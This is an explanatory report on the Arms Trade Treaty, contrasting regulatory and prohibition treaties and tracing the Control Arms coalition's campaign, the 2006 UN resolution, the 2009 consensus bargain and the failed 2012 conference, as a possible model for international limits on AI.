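# The Control Arms coalition and the Arms Trade Treaty as a model for international limits on AI

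## Two kinds of weapons treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty is a United Nations agreement on the international trade in conventional weapons, which range from rifles to warships and exclude nuclear, chemical and biological arms. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, it took effect on 24 December 2014, and by November 2026 118 states had joined. It requires governments to assess arms exports before allowing them, and to refuse some, but it does not ban any weapon. Control Arms, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), campaigned for the treaty for ten years. Governments and campaigners now disagree about international limits on autonomous weapons and advanced artificial intelligence, and the treaty is a worked example of a global rule for something that every state owns and intends to keep.

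### Regulation and prohibition

A regulatory treaty leaves a weapon or technology lawful but sets conditions on acts such as exporting it. A prohibition treaty forbids a whole class of weapon or technology, usually by banning its use, production, stockpiling and transfer. For example, the Arms Trade Treaty regulates the export of rifles, while the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel landmines.

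Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell ten thousand rifles to a foreign army. Rifles are small arms, one of the eight categories covered by the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). If the manufacturer's government is a party to the treaty, it must assess the order before licensing the export. It must refuse if it knows that the buyer would use the rifles for genocide or war crimes, or if it finds an "overriding risk" (which the treaty does not define) of certain other harms. Otherwise the sale can go ahead. The treaty does not stop the factory from making rifles or the army from keeping and firing them. Its preamble recognises that states have "legitimate political, security, economic and commercial interests" in the arms trade.

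Now suppose the order is for anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. The Mine Ban Convention (1997), concluded in Oslo that September, covers these weapons. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, and must destroy the mines they have. Officials don't weigh the buyer's record, because even a good one would not make the sale lawful. Narrow exceptions let a party keep or transfer a few mines for training in detection and clearance, and transfer mines for destruction.

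The two kinds of treaty differ in their rules, and the same weapon can fall under either. Governments regulated anti-personnel mines before many of them agreed to a ban. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework for restricting particular weapons, outlawed mines that detectors cannot find. It also confined mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves to fenced, marked and monitored areas, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two UN disarmament officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026). Both types of treaty can combine bans with restrictions. The Arms Trade Treaty flatly prohibits some transfers, such as arming a known war criminal, but it does not ban any weapon as such.

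### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The first step in turning a treaty text into a legal obligation is adoption, which the United Nations Treaty Collection defines as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the proposed text. Adoption does not bind any state, so a state can vote for a treaty in the General Assembly and never join it.

States then sign the treaty, and for most large treaties this step is also preliminary. A signatory does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms, but under the general law of treaties it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Giving notice of this is informally called "unsigning".

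A signatory consents to a treaty's full terms by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect. In both cases the state deposits a document with an official custodian (for the Arms Trade Treaty, the UN Secretary-General) and becomes a state party once the treaty is in force for it.

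Most treaties enter into force once a fixed number of states have ratified them. The Arms Trade Treaty required fifty ratifications and then a ninety-day wait, while the Mine Ban Convention required forty and a wait of about half a year. Some treaties also require ratification by certain named states, which lets any one of those states keep the treaty from taking effect. Neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the Mine Ban Convention has this condition, so both could take effect without the largest military powers.

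The Arms Trade Treaty also lets a state make reservations, which are declarations that exclude or alter the effect of a provision for that state, as long as they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Mine Ban Convention permits no reservations and is harder to leave. A party to the Arms Trade Treaty can withdraw on ninety days' notice without giving reasons. A party to the Mine Ban Convention must give six months' notice and full reasons, and must inform the UN Security Council. If it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends.

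### Consensus and voting

States first have to agree on a text. In UN disarmament talks, a decision passes by consensus when no state formally objects. This is a lower bar than unanimity. As Ebo and Prizeman explain, a state may dislike parts of a text, put its complaints on the record and still let it through. But any single state can block the decision by formally objecting.

According to a procedural note by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission (2007), each state has one vote in the General Assembly's committees, and a text passes if more states vote yes than no. It can therefore pass even if the states with the most weapons oppose it.

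Many governments favour consensus because disarmament touches national security. They hold that a rule will be credible, and that states will carry it out, only if no state concerned has rejected it. Opponents point to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that the rule allows states to "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is. After one breakdown, Reaching Critical Will (2013), an NGO project that follows disarmament talks, wrote that the UN had last adopted a weapons treaty by consensus in 1992, with the Chemical Weapons Convention. That count leaves out the protocols on mines and blinding lasers that states added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in the mid-1990s, but new treaties were still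 scarce.

Supporters of stalled treaties have sometimes bypassed the consensus rule. In 1996 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty stalled in the Conference on Disarmament, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote although India voted against it. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty also took their text to a General Assembly vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had objected to the final draft.

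Some arrangements combine consensus and majority voting. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must try to reach consensus on any amendment, but if they fail, they may adopt it by a three-quarters majority. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a paper from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, proposes majority decisions for the CCW, with consensus kept as a political aim.

Consensus is easy to overrate because a government can use the threat of an objection to weaken a treaty text for everyone else, join the consensus on it, and then decline to ratify it. Adopting the text by vote removes that threat, but it also removes one reason for a reluctant power to keep negotiating.

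### The arms trade before 2013

Governments already controlled arms exports before the treaty. The Small Arms Survey (2009), a research project in Geneva, compared 26 major exporters of small arms and found that all had export controls and licensing procedures, though these varied considerably in procedure and content. One country might allow an export that another would refuse. Oxfam's *National Implementation of the proposed Arms Trade Treaty*, a guide for governments, described the national and regional rules of the time as a patchwork whose gaps could let dangerous transfers through.

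The strongest international tool was the arms embargo. The UN Security Council can forbid arms supplies to a named country or group, and its decision binds every UN member. But the Council must agree on each target, and it usually acts only after a crisis has begun. The panels that monitor embargoes also regularly found violations.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991, had a more modest purpose. Governments report their imports and exports of major weapons to it, but reporting a sale did nothing to make the sale unlawful. *Implications of States' Views on an Arms Trade Treaty*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the Register as a means of transparency and embargoes as a means of restriction. It also became less useful, because most wars after the Cold War took place inside states and were fought with small arms, while the Register concentrated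 on heavier equipment. The Arms Control Association's *1991 Arms Trade Control Efforts and Their Echoes* links this mismatch to a gradual decline in states' willingness to take part.

Arms-exporting countries agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1995. Its members exchange information and undertake to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms through their national policies. It is not legally binding, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for arms export controls* points out, and countries that only import arms are not members. In 2001, a UN conference produced a Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms. Some had hoped it would produce a binding instrument, but governments agreed only to political commitments.

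The European Union went furthest. Its 1998 Code of Conduct committed members to refuse an export where there was a "clear risk" that the buyer would use the weapons for internal repression. NGOs had drafted a legally binding code, but governments adopted one that was only politically binding, according to *Civil society and the drive towards an Arms Trade Treaty*, a 2010 background paper by Mack and Wood written from the campaign's side. The EU made its rules legally binding only in December 2008, and they did not apply to the United States, Russia or China.

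In April 2008 a Chinese ship, the *An Yue Jiang*, sailed for southern Africa with three million rounds of ammunition for Zimbabwe, where the state was using violence against unarmed civilians. Dock workers in South Africa and Angola refused to unload it, human rights lawyers went to court, and after an international outcry China said it would recall the ship. Mack and Wood argue that the resistance came from dockers and lawyers because no global legal instrument set a standard for the exporter. National licensing existed almost everywhere that mattered, but there was no binding global rule about when a government had to refuse an export.

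### What a weaker rule might be worth

The groups that set out to fill this gap belonged to a wider movement for humanitarian disarmament, which seeks arms limits mainly to prevent civilian suffering and usually works through coalitions of NGOs and willing states. Its model success was the campaign against landmines. Mack and Wood note that this campaign encouraged the former Costa Rican president Óscar Arias and other Nobel peace laureates to promote a code for the arms trade in 1997. The movement still groups the two causes together. *Looking Ahead* (Fruet, 2026), on the movement's website, previews meetings on the Arms Trade Treaty, autonomous weapons and cluster munitions in a single calendar.

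The Arms Trade Treaty is still an unusual member of that family. Jaramillo, in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, describes it as strongly founded on humanitarian principles, yet as an arms control regime, not a disarmament one. Its supporters wanted fewer civilians killed but accepted that the arms trade would continue. Whether that was a good compromise matters for any technology that some states will not give up, because governments that cannot agree on a ban must decide whether a conditional rule that powerful states accept is worth more than a stricter one they refuse.

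The 2017 nuclear ban is an extreme example of the stricter kind of treaty. Negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, and no nuclear-armed state took part. France complained that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, citing its alliance obligations and the treaty's weak provisions for verification. These objections have some force, but France has nuclear weapons, so its prediction was partly a statement of its own plans. Supporters of a ban can reply that a clear rule puts pressure on the states outside it, and that powerful states may accept a milder rule because it requires little of them. This reply can't be dismissed without looking at what states did afterwards.

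A fair comparison has to cover who joins, what the treaty forbids, who judges, how others find breaches, what behaviour changes, and how easily states can leave.

When a few countries sell most of the weapons, the share of the trade that a treaty's parties account for matters more than the number of parties. The scope of the prohibition can mislead in the same way, because a treaty that forbids only a few acts may protect more people than a broader one if states ignore the broader one.

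The two types of treaty differ most in who judges compliance. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the exporting government assesses the risk of its own sale, often one it wants to make. A total ban leaves far less to assess, and an outsider who finds a forbidden mine in an army's depot has something close to proof that the ban was broken.

Outsiders still need a way to check whether a country is complying. Parties to the Mine Ban Convention can decide by majority to send up to nine experts into a country suspected of violating it, on 72 hours' notice. The Arms Trade Treaty has no such provision. It leaves enforcement to national law and relies on annual reports, from which governments may omit commercially sensitive or national security information.

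Changed behaviour is the hardest of the six to establish. A government that joins a treaty may already have had similar rules, as EU members did, and there is seldom a public record of a sale that didn't happen. The evidence has to come from cases in which a party wanted to sell or use a weapon but held back. Ease of exit is simpler to observe. The two treaties' notice periods for withdrawal differ by about three months, but that difference is less informative than whether governments leave once they feel threatened and what consequences they face if they do.

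## How the Control Arms coalition built support, 2003–2009

### From a code of conduct to a treaty

The campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty grew out of an effort by European NGOs to keep weapons from abusive governments. After the 1991 Gulf War, the public learned that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had armed Iraq and that several had also armed Iran. In 1993, staff from Amnesty International, Saferworld, the British American Security Information Council and the World Development Movement met in an Amnesty office in London and began to draft a binding code of conduct for arms exports. They aimed the first draft at the European Union for tactical reasons, according to Amnesty International's *The long journey towards an Arms Trade Treaty* (2013).

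In 1997, Óscar Arias and his fellow Nobel laureates proposed an International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers. Under the code, a country that wanted to buy weapons had to promote democracy, protect human rights and be open about its military spending, among other things. Governments gave it little support. Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014) explains that a country failing any one of these criteria would in effect have faced an arms embargo. On a strict reading, even a democracy could not have bought weapons if it was secretive about its defence budget.

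When the laureates and NGOs circulated a revised code to all UN members in November 2000, disarmament experts laughed at them, as Brian Wood of Amnesty recalls. Sympathetic diplomats told them that the legal side needed more work. The NGOs went back to lawyers at Cambridge University and by 2001 had a draft Framework Convention on International Arms Transfers, with some 200 references to existing international standards. Under the draft, exporters would judge each sale separately, against obligations that states had already accepted elsewhere. Governments could dismiss the earlier code as the opinion of NGOs and prize-winners, but it was more awkward to explain why they would not apply their own commitments to their arms sales.

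The NGOs soon began to call their proposal the Arms Trade Treaty, and in 2002 their steering committee decided that the treaty needed a popular campaign. Amnesty and the development charity Oxfam agreed to run one, and the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), which links local groups working against gun violence, joined them. They launched Control Arms on 9 October 2003. By the campaign's count, only Mali, Costa Rica and Cambodia publicly backed a treaty at that point. Holtom and Wezeman add Finland and Iceland in *Towards an arms trade treaty?*, a chapter in the 2007 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. None of these countries was a large arms exporter.

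Much of what is known about the next ten years comes from people who worked on the campaign. The fullest account is Green and Macdonald's *Power and Change* (2015), a case study published by Oxfam. Macdonald worked on the campaign at Oxfam and then for Control Arms. The study relies partly on evaluations that Oxfam needed to justify the work to its managers and funders, including an unpublished 2012 review that found the campaign's influence "very unusual". Insiders know things that nobody else does, but they have reasons to think their work was decisive, and their memories change over time. The launch press release, Amnesty International, Oxfam and IANSA's *Launch Of Global Control Arms Campaign* (2003), mentions "over 50 countries". Green and Macdonald put the figure at 70, and Amnesty International's *Timeline of Arms Trade Treaty Campaign Landmarks* (2013) puts it at more than a hundred.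 UN records can confirm the votes and dates, but they are much less help in explaining why a particular government changed its mind.

### Why the founders asked for conditions

Unlike the landmine campaigners who inspired them, the founders did not ask for a ban. States claim a right to arm themselves for self-defence, which the UN Charter recognises, and they need weapons for police forces and peacekeepers. A ban on the trade would have cut off countries without arms factories while those with factories could still supply themselves. Many of the governments whose votes the campaign needed import nearly all their weapons.

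The founders also thought the harm from a weapon depended on who received it. An anti-personnel mine endangers civilians whoever lays it, but the danger from a rifle depends much more on who holds it. Amnesty International's *Towards an Arms Trade Treaty* (2005), a briefing for the campaign, gives Haiti as an example. The United States shipped 2,657 weapons to the Haitian police in August 2004. The police needed them because they were facing heavily armed gangs. But in one two-week period that October there were at least 11 summary and unlawful killings, and many Haitians feared that the force was itself becoming a source of criminal violence. Settling a case like this means deciding whether this police force should receive these guns before anyone has vetted and retrained its officers, and a rule about rifles in general can't do that.

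Conditions also let the campaigners say that they were asking for nothing new. Amnesty's briefing cited existing legal obligations. Security Council embargoes already bound every state. The Geneva Conventions required their 191 parties to "ensure respect" for the laws of war, which Amnesty took to cover other states' conduct as well as their own. Under rules on state responsibility completed in 2001, a state that knowingly helps another to break international law shares the responsibility. Amnesty concluded that a transfer must not go ahead if the exporter knows, or should know, that the recipient is likely to use the weapons unlawfully. This went further than the 2001 rule, which requires actual knowledge of the circumstances.

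The choice had drawbacks. Mack and Wood admit that the campaign struggled to find a message as powerful as "ban landmines!", because it was asking officials to apply several criteria to one sale after another. Press attention was limited and came in bursts. The briefing also describes how two governments applied the same EU criteria and reached different decisions. In 2002 Germany refused on human rights grounds to sell 65,000 assault rifles to Nepal, while Belgium agreed to supply it with 5,500 light machine guns. Amnesty used the case to argue for clearer standards, which would probably have helped but would still have left each government to judge its own sales.

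### Winning governments region by region

With so few backers, Control Arms began by looking for one government in each region to champion the treaty, expecting its neighbours to follow gradually. NGOs and friendly governments met in Cambridge, Helsinki and Dar es Salaam, and the group grew each time. At Dar es Salaam in February 2005, 31 states agreed to keep working on global principles for arms transfers. That summer, 55 states spoke favourably of a treaty at a UN meeting on small arms.

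Publicity at home gave governments a reason to volunteer. The campaign's main tool was the Million Faces petition, which people signed by sending in a picture of themselves. Supporters collected pictures with a camel caravan in Mali, elephants in India and a racing longboat in Cambodia, and people from more than 160 countries took part. Julius Arile, a Kenyan survivor of armed violence, was the millionth person to sign, and he handed the petition to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan in June 2006.

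By then the lobbyists were tracking each government's position in colour-coded spreadsheets, which they kept updating. They sorted states into "champions", "progressive supporters", "swingers", "undecided" and "sceptics". They also recorded each state's view on individual parts of the proposed treaty, since a government might want a treaty but object to a human rights test or to any mention of development. From this, campaigners knew which official to see about which provision. They worked alongside the champions, tried to move the middle groups up a category, and concentrated on isolating the sceptics or answering their arguments.

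Regional agreements gave campaigners practice for the global treaty. They lobbied the West African bloc ECOWAS to turn its voluntary moratorium on small arms into a binding convention, and pressed for the same risk assessment they wanted in the global treaty. A government that had accepted the rule regionally was more likely to defend it at the UN. The United Nations' *International Arms Trade Treaty Aim of Draft Resolution Approved by Disarmament Committee* (2006) offers some independent support for this. It reports that during the UN debate of October 2006, Nigeria's delegate urged other countries to take the new ECOWAS convention as their guide and acknowledged the prominent role of civil society.

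In 2007 the Secretary-General asked governments what a treaty should contain. Such requests usually bring in ten or twelve replies, and this one brought 101. Campaigners ran "People's Consultations" in more than 50 countries at the same time, and prompted or helped with many of the government submissions. Of 92 submissions that Mack and Wood discuss, 72 accepted that exporters should consider whether a buyer might use the weapons for at least some violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The replies are among the better evidence for the campaign's influence because they can be counted, though they don't show how many of these governments would later refuse a sale.

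Control Arms had African campaigners approach Chinese officials, because the officials distrusted NGOs that they saw as Western, but China had an interest in stability in Africa. The campaigners also encouraged African governments to raise the treaty with Beijing. Green and Macdonald credit this approach, at least in part, for China's later acceptance that the treaty would cover small arms and ammunition. They may be right, but they offer no Chinese source, and China had other reasons to care about its standing with African governments.

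In the Middle East the coalition aimed only to prevent a united Arab bloc against the treaty, and Arabic-speaking campaigners from the region took the lead. Green and Macdonald judge that this worked, and list Morocco, Libya, Tunisia and Jordan as consistent yes votes. Libya's support looks less certain in the UN record. In 2006 its delegate, speaking on behalf of the Arab countries, said that the text overlooked a number of considerations and that many states still had reservations.

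As the work moved to the UN, the coalition offered governments practical help. Small delegations often can't afford specialist lawyers, which puts them at a disadvantage when a large power proposes new wording. In 2010 Oxfam set up ATT Legal to advise them, and by July 2012 the service had 65 lawyers across all continents and time zones. The coalition also published about 50 reports in ten years, and some delegates repeated passages from Oxfam's research word for word. By the final talks, at least 15 campaigners were sitting on government delegations, which gave the coalition access to meetings closed to NGOs.

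### Arms makers, investors and the British government

Control Arms was able to recruit arms manufacturers because it sought to regulate arms sales rather than ban them. It started with the Defence Manufacturers Association, the trade body for British arms companies. These companies already worked under British export controls, and the association backed a treaty because it would put similar rules on foreign competitors, as the former campaigner Marilyn Croser explains in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Achieving a binding instrument on business & human rights*. In 2006 the association and Control Arms together presented the British part of the Million Faces petition to the Foreign Office, and the unusual pairing attracted press attention.

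Support then spread to manufacturers elsewhere in Europe. North American companies never publicly supported the treaty, but campaigners believe they helped by not actively opposing it. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun owners' lobby, did oppose it, sending speakers to UN meetings as an accredited NGO and telling Americans that the treaty would take away their guns. Control Arms also recruited retired generals and former war correspondents because it thought arms makers would listen to them. By 2012, after meetings in London, Paris, New York and Brussels, Oxfam could claim the support of investors worth $3 trillion, including the banks Crédit Agricole and Standard Chartered. That figure is the size of the investors, not an amount they gave to the campaign.

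The coalition's most valuable new supporter was the British government. Pressure had been building in Parliament, where Roger Berry, a Labour MP, proposed a motion for a treaty in November 2003 and more than 200 MPs signed it. On 30 September 2004 the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, told the Labour Party conference that Britain would work for a treaty. Britain was the first major arms exporter and the first permanent member of the Security Council to do so. Wood was meeting EU officials in The Hague that day and remembers that many of them did not know the announcement was coming.

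Straw gave few details, and the Arms Control Association's *British Call for Arms Trade Treaty* (2004) noted that he seemed to have only small arms in mind. In March 2005, he gave a fuller speech at an event hosted by Saferworld and included tanks and combat aircraft. He wanted binding standards for exports rather than a ban on the trade, and said the treaty should include the world's major exporters. Britain's support carried particular weight because, according to The Independent, the country was then the second-largest exporter of military equipment, with sales of about $4 billion a year.

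EU foreign ministers endorsed a treaty in October 2005, and many African and Latin American governments backed it around the same time. Independent and campaign accounts agree that Britain's decision was the turning point, but Britain's motives are less clear. Croser links the decision to the trade association's support, while Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell, in *Lessons learned*, credit hard lobbying by NGOs. Holtom and Wezeman suggest the industry's support could be a sign that the British government did not expect a treaty to affect its export controls or arms sales much. All three explanations can be true, and the last is the most important for judging the treaty. A treaty that changed little for Britain could still change something for other exporters.

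### Money and strains inside the coalition

No one has a figure for the total cost of the campaign. Oxfam's core team had a budget of around £400,000 a year, and from 2011 the Control Arms secretariat had about $500,000 a year. Other members contributed varying amounts, mostly in staff time. These sums are small for a decade of work in dozens of countries, but they exclude the salaries that member organisations paid.

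From 2008, almost all the money for Oxfam's work on arms control came from funders who tied it to particular purposes. One was Britain's Department for International Development, so the British government was helping to pay for lobbying around a UN process in which it was also a leading participant. This is a reason for caution about describing the campaign as an independent movement pushing reluctant governments. It doesn't show that Britain dictated the campaign's positions, and on several points the campaigners pressed for stronger language than Britain and its partners had proposed.

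Oxfam had planned for three years of campaigning, which is normal for a large charity. After the first UN resolution passed in 2006, its staff argued over whether to go on. Some thought a long legal project distracted from emergencies, where advocacy could save lives quickly. The arms team continued its work, but somewhat outside Oxfam's main priorities. Its members sometimes felt unsupported, but they could make decisions during negotiations without waiting for several layers of approval.

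The coalition's size caused a similar problem. It brought 250 to 300 people to the main UN meetings, from organisations with different politics and working habits. A leadership team with regional and specialist heads (for law, media and research, for example) could decide quickly, but members also expected a say. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell, who took part for Saferworld, write that Control Arms "struggled constantly" to balance the two.

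Members and friendly governments also disagreed about what to give up. Some governments wanted above all to keep Russia and China on board, and were willing to weaken the text to do it. Most campaigners, along with Norway and Mexico, preferred a stronger treaty because they thought its norms would eventually influence states that stayed out. Green and Macdonald think the argument for keeping everyone on board was partly sincere and partly an excuse for delay.

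### Reformers and blockaders

Other opponents of the arms trade thought Control Arms was asking for too little. After Straw's speech in March 2005, the London-based Campaign Against Arms Trade said that a treaty was welcome but "should completely ban the international trade in arms". It also said that arms companies dictated the government's export policy. If so, a treaty that both the government and the arms industry supported was unlikely to restrict either of them much.

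In *Thinking Internationally About The Arms Trade*, the political scientist Anna Stavrianakis contrasts two protests from 2015. In September, activists from the Stop the Arms Fair coalition blocked a road in London to keep military vehicles out of DSEI, one of the world's largest arms fairs. Two weeks earlier, Control Arms activists had built a life-size sand tank on a beach in Cancún, where the treaty's members were holding their first conference, and called on them to set tough standards. Stavrianakis attributes the different tactics to different views of the problem. Diplomats can fix a lack of rules, but if the problem is the close relationship between governments and arms companies, a treaty written by those governments leaves the cause in place. Some critics go further and say the treaty legitimises arms sales.

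The campaigners answer that they changed the form of their proposal but kept its purpose. According to Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell, the 1997 code had failed because governments found it too ambitious, and presenting it as existing law won over a growing number of states without giving up its principles. The campaign also kept up pressure on governments from outside. That was its only approach at first, but it worked mostly alongside governments between 2008 and 2011 and combined the two approaches in the final negotiations.

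This answer is partly right. The central rule, that nobody should supply weapons likely to be used for serious abuses, remained from the early drafts through to the principles the coalition was promoting in 2010. But the later list of grounds for refusing a sale omits the 1997 code's proposed test of whether a buyer promoted democracy. A system for judging individual sales also doesn't address Stop the Arms Fair's complaint that governments should not promote arms exports at all. Control Arms could recruit exporters and manufacturers partly because it did not take up that complaint. The blockaders had no comparable route to a rule that would bind governments around the world.

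### The 2006 resolution

In July 2006 a UN conference to review the 2001 programme on illicit small arms ended without agreement on a final document. The conference worked by consensus, and the United States was among a handful of states that resisted global guidelines on transfers. Sierra Leone's delegate complained that others had used consensus "as a weapon to destroy the work we have done". But supporters of a treaty had used the conference to sound out other governments, and the responses encouraged them to try the General Assembly, where they would need only a majority.

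On 24 July, seven "co-authors" circulated a draft resolution: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The group included Britain, an arms exporter; Kenya, which suffered from gun violence; and at least one state from nearly every region. By 10 October they had 77 co-sponsors. The draft asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and then appoint a group of experts to examine whether a binding treaty was feasible and what it might cover, but it did not commit anyone to a treaty. It also acknowledged every state's right to make, import, export and keep conventional arms for self-defence.

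The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 26 October by 139 votes to one, with 24 abstentions. On 6 December the full Assembly adopted it by 153 to one, again with 24 abstentions. Both times, the United States cast the only vote against it.

American officials argued that a standard acceptable to everyone would fall far below what US law already required, and that they had to vote no to protect their higher standard. This argument was not very convincing, because a global minimum does not stop a country from keeping stricter rules. Holtom and Wezeman also point out that in 1999 Congress had told the president to seek an international agreement to restrict arms sales to abusive governments.

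The abstainers had different worries. China said the legal arms trade was complex and sensitive, and warned against haste. Russia's delegate blamed the illegal trade and asked how anyone would tell a responsible sale from an irresponsible one. Cuba, which described itself as the target of a hostile superpower, said it needed conventional weapons because it had no nuclear ones. Iran complained that the text asked for experts before governments had given their views, and said a treaty without the major arms producers would be unproductive.

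Iran's last point was fair, whatever its motives. The campaign itself had stated at its launch that the five permanent members of the Security Council accounted for 88 per cent of the world's conventional arms exports. Britain and France supported the resolution, China and Russia abstained, and the United States opposed it. In three years the coalition had won over most of the world's governments, but not the ones responsible for most of the arms trade.

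The vote still started a process that the sceptics found hard to stop. Experts from 28 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, met in 2008 and agreed by consensus that the subject deserved further consideration. Campaigners had hoped for more and feared years of inconclusive talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty* records that late that year the General Assembly set up a working group open to all states, with the United States again casting the only vote against. When the group met in 2009, delegates were largely discussing when and how to create a treaty rather than whether there would be one. That October the Obama administration reversed the American position, on condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus.

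## The negotiations and the vote, 2009–2013

### The bargain of 2009

On 14 October 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said in a written statement that the United States would actively support negotiations as long as the treaty conference made its decisions by consensus. A draft resolution before the General Assembly's disarmament committee already included a consensus provision, which many observers saw as a concession to Washington (Arms Control Association, 2009).

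Even before the reversal, American officials had indicated in 2008 that they would probably have supported that year's resolution if it had included a consensus rule, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports Arms Trade Treaty Process*. Some observers also thought that American leaders did not want another treaty to go ahead without them, as the ban on cluster munitions just had.

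Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher gave the fuller argument in remarks prepared for a meeting in Washington. A handful of states dominate the arms trade, and Tauscher argued that a treaty without important players would be "worse than having no document at all". She conceded that one state might hold up the talks to win something for itself, and proposed making such behaviour visible so that the state would face public and diplomatic pressure.

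This was hard to reconcile with what American diplomats had said when they voted no in 2008. In a statement quoted in Fellmeth (2012), *The U.N. Arms Trade Treaty*, they predicted that some major exporters would refuse any treaty with meaningful controls, and that the only way to get all of them to sign was to weaken it. If they were right, a consensus rule would let those exporters weaken the treaty.

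Oxfam and Amnesty welcomed the new American position but urged governments to reject its condition that the conference decide by consensus. In Amnesty International's *US joins Arms Trade Treaty talks, but at high price* (2009), they warned that a single state could block the process. Acheson's *A pause for reflection* (2012) reports that Mexico and at least eight European governments also voiced concern, including Norway, which said that a veto for everyone would "seriously undermine the credibility of the process". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, disliked the bargain for the opposite reason, arguing that the United States could not make sure the conference would stick to consensus.

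On 30 October the committee approved the resolution by 153 votes to one, with 19 abstentions. Zimbabwe voted against it, and China, India, Pakistan and Russia were among those that abstained.

Supporters of the treaty gained the backing of the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, and four weeks in 2012 to write a legally binding treaty. Earlier resolutions had only asked for studies and discussions. In return, supporters gave up the majority voting that had carried the process through the General Assembly since 2006. The United States dropped its outright opposition and gained the power to block any text it disliked. Iran, Syria and every other UN member gained the same power, including the abstainers, which had conceded nothing for it.

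### From "substantial" to "overriding" risk

A preparatory committee met four times between July 2010 and February 2012. Roberto García Moritán, an Argentine ambassador who had already led the expert group and the working group, led these talks and then the conference. No government had to accept a final text yet, and his working paper grew stronger with each meeting. It came to include a proposal by Amnesty International and the International Committee of the Red Cross that governments be required to refuse an arms transfer if there was a substantial risk that the arms would be used in serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Amnesty counts this among the campaign's landmarks.

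The conference began in New York in July 2012 with almost two days of argument over the status of Palestine and the Holy See. Delegates did not agree on a programme of work until 9 July, a week into the four-week meeting. *The ATT* (2012), an account on the blog Arms Control Law, adds that sceptical governments used the dispute to reopen the rules of procedure and exclude NGOs from half of the meetings.

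Kmentt took part in the negotiations as head of disarmament at Austria's foreign ministry and describes them in *The ATT Talks*. The open meetings ran into the early hours while Iran, North Korea and Syria filibustered. García Moritán did the substantive negotiating in small groups that brought together the big exporters and importers, several states that wanted a strong treaty and a few mediators.

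The hardest compromise was over ammunition. The United States refused to report or trace its ammunition exports, and Russia and China did not want the treaty to cover ammunition at all. Many African governments were ready to walk out if the treaty excluded it. García Moritán moved ammunition into a separate provision, so that exporters would have to assess the risk of a sale but not report it.

China dropped its resistance to covering small arms and to tests based on human rights and humanitarian law. But it blocked a clause that would have let regional organisations join, because the European Union had an arms embargo against it. India was fairly comfortable with the final draft, which contained ambiguous wording it had promoted. In a joint statement, 74 countries had asked for "substantial risk" to be the threshold for refusing an export, but the draft of 26 July required refusal only for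 an "overriding risk".

Observers disagreed about whether the text had improved over the month. Acheson, who followed the talks for Reaching Critical Will, thought the drafts had grown weaker to suit the United States, Russia, China and India. *The ATT* is more favourable, because the last draft contained a clear duty to refuse exports on the basis of a risk assessment and García Moritán's draft of 3 July had not. Both assessments are fair, since the negotiators had agreed on a duty to refuse exports but had made it easier for a government to find that the duty did not apply.

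### The wrong government objects

On the last day, 27 July, the American delegation said it needed more time. It was acting on instructions from the White House, according to The Global Observatory's *The UN Conference on an Arms Trade Treaty* (2012). The delegation said it had no "core" objections to the draft, and it had already won most of what it wanted.

The most likely explanation is domestic politics. A presidential election was just over three months away, the National Rifle Association was campaigning against the treaty, and the previous day 51 senators had written to President Obama threatening to oppose it. Kmentt doubted that the administration could have agreed to an arms trade treaty in an election year, almost regardless of its contents.

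Accounts differ on which states joined the American request. Kmentt, Acheson and the Control Arms statement in Oxfam's *Lack of Political Courage by Major Players Blamed for Delay in Negotiations* all name Cuba, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. An Associated Press report, CBS News' *Arms treaty negotiations fail in U.N*, names Russia and China. Brian Wood of Amnesty also blames China in the Control Arms statement, although the coalition's own list leaves it out. China probably did ask for more time after the Americans did, but it might not have blocked the treaty alone. Kmentt thought China was ready to accept the text.

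According to *The ATT*, key governments had expected the conference to fail and had planned for it. They wanted a text that only a few hostile states, such as Syria, Iran, Venezuela or North Korea, would oppose. Supporters would then take the text to the General Assembly, as Australia had done with the nuclear test ban in 1996. The plan did not account for an objection from the United States.

It's uncertain how close the conference came to agreement. Kmentt thought that China, India and Russia would more likely than not have let the treaty through if Washington had backed it. *The ATT* presents agreement as less likely, citing Russian and Chinese reservations and African anger over ammunition.

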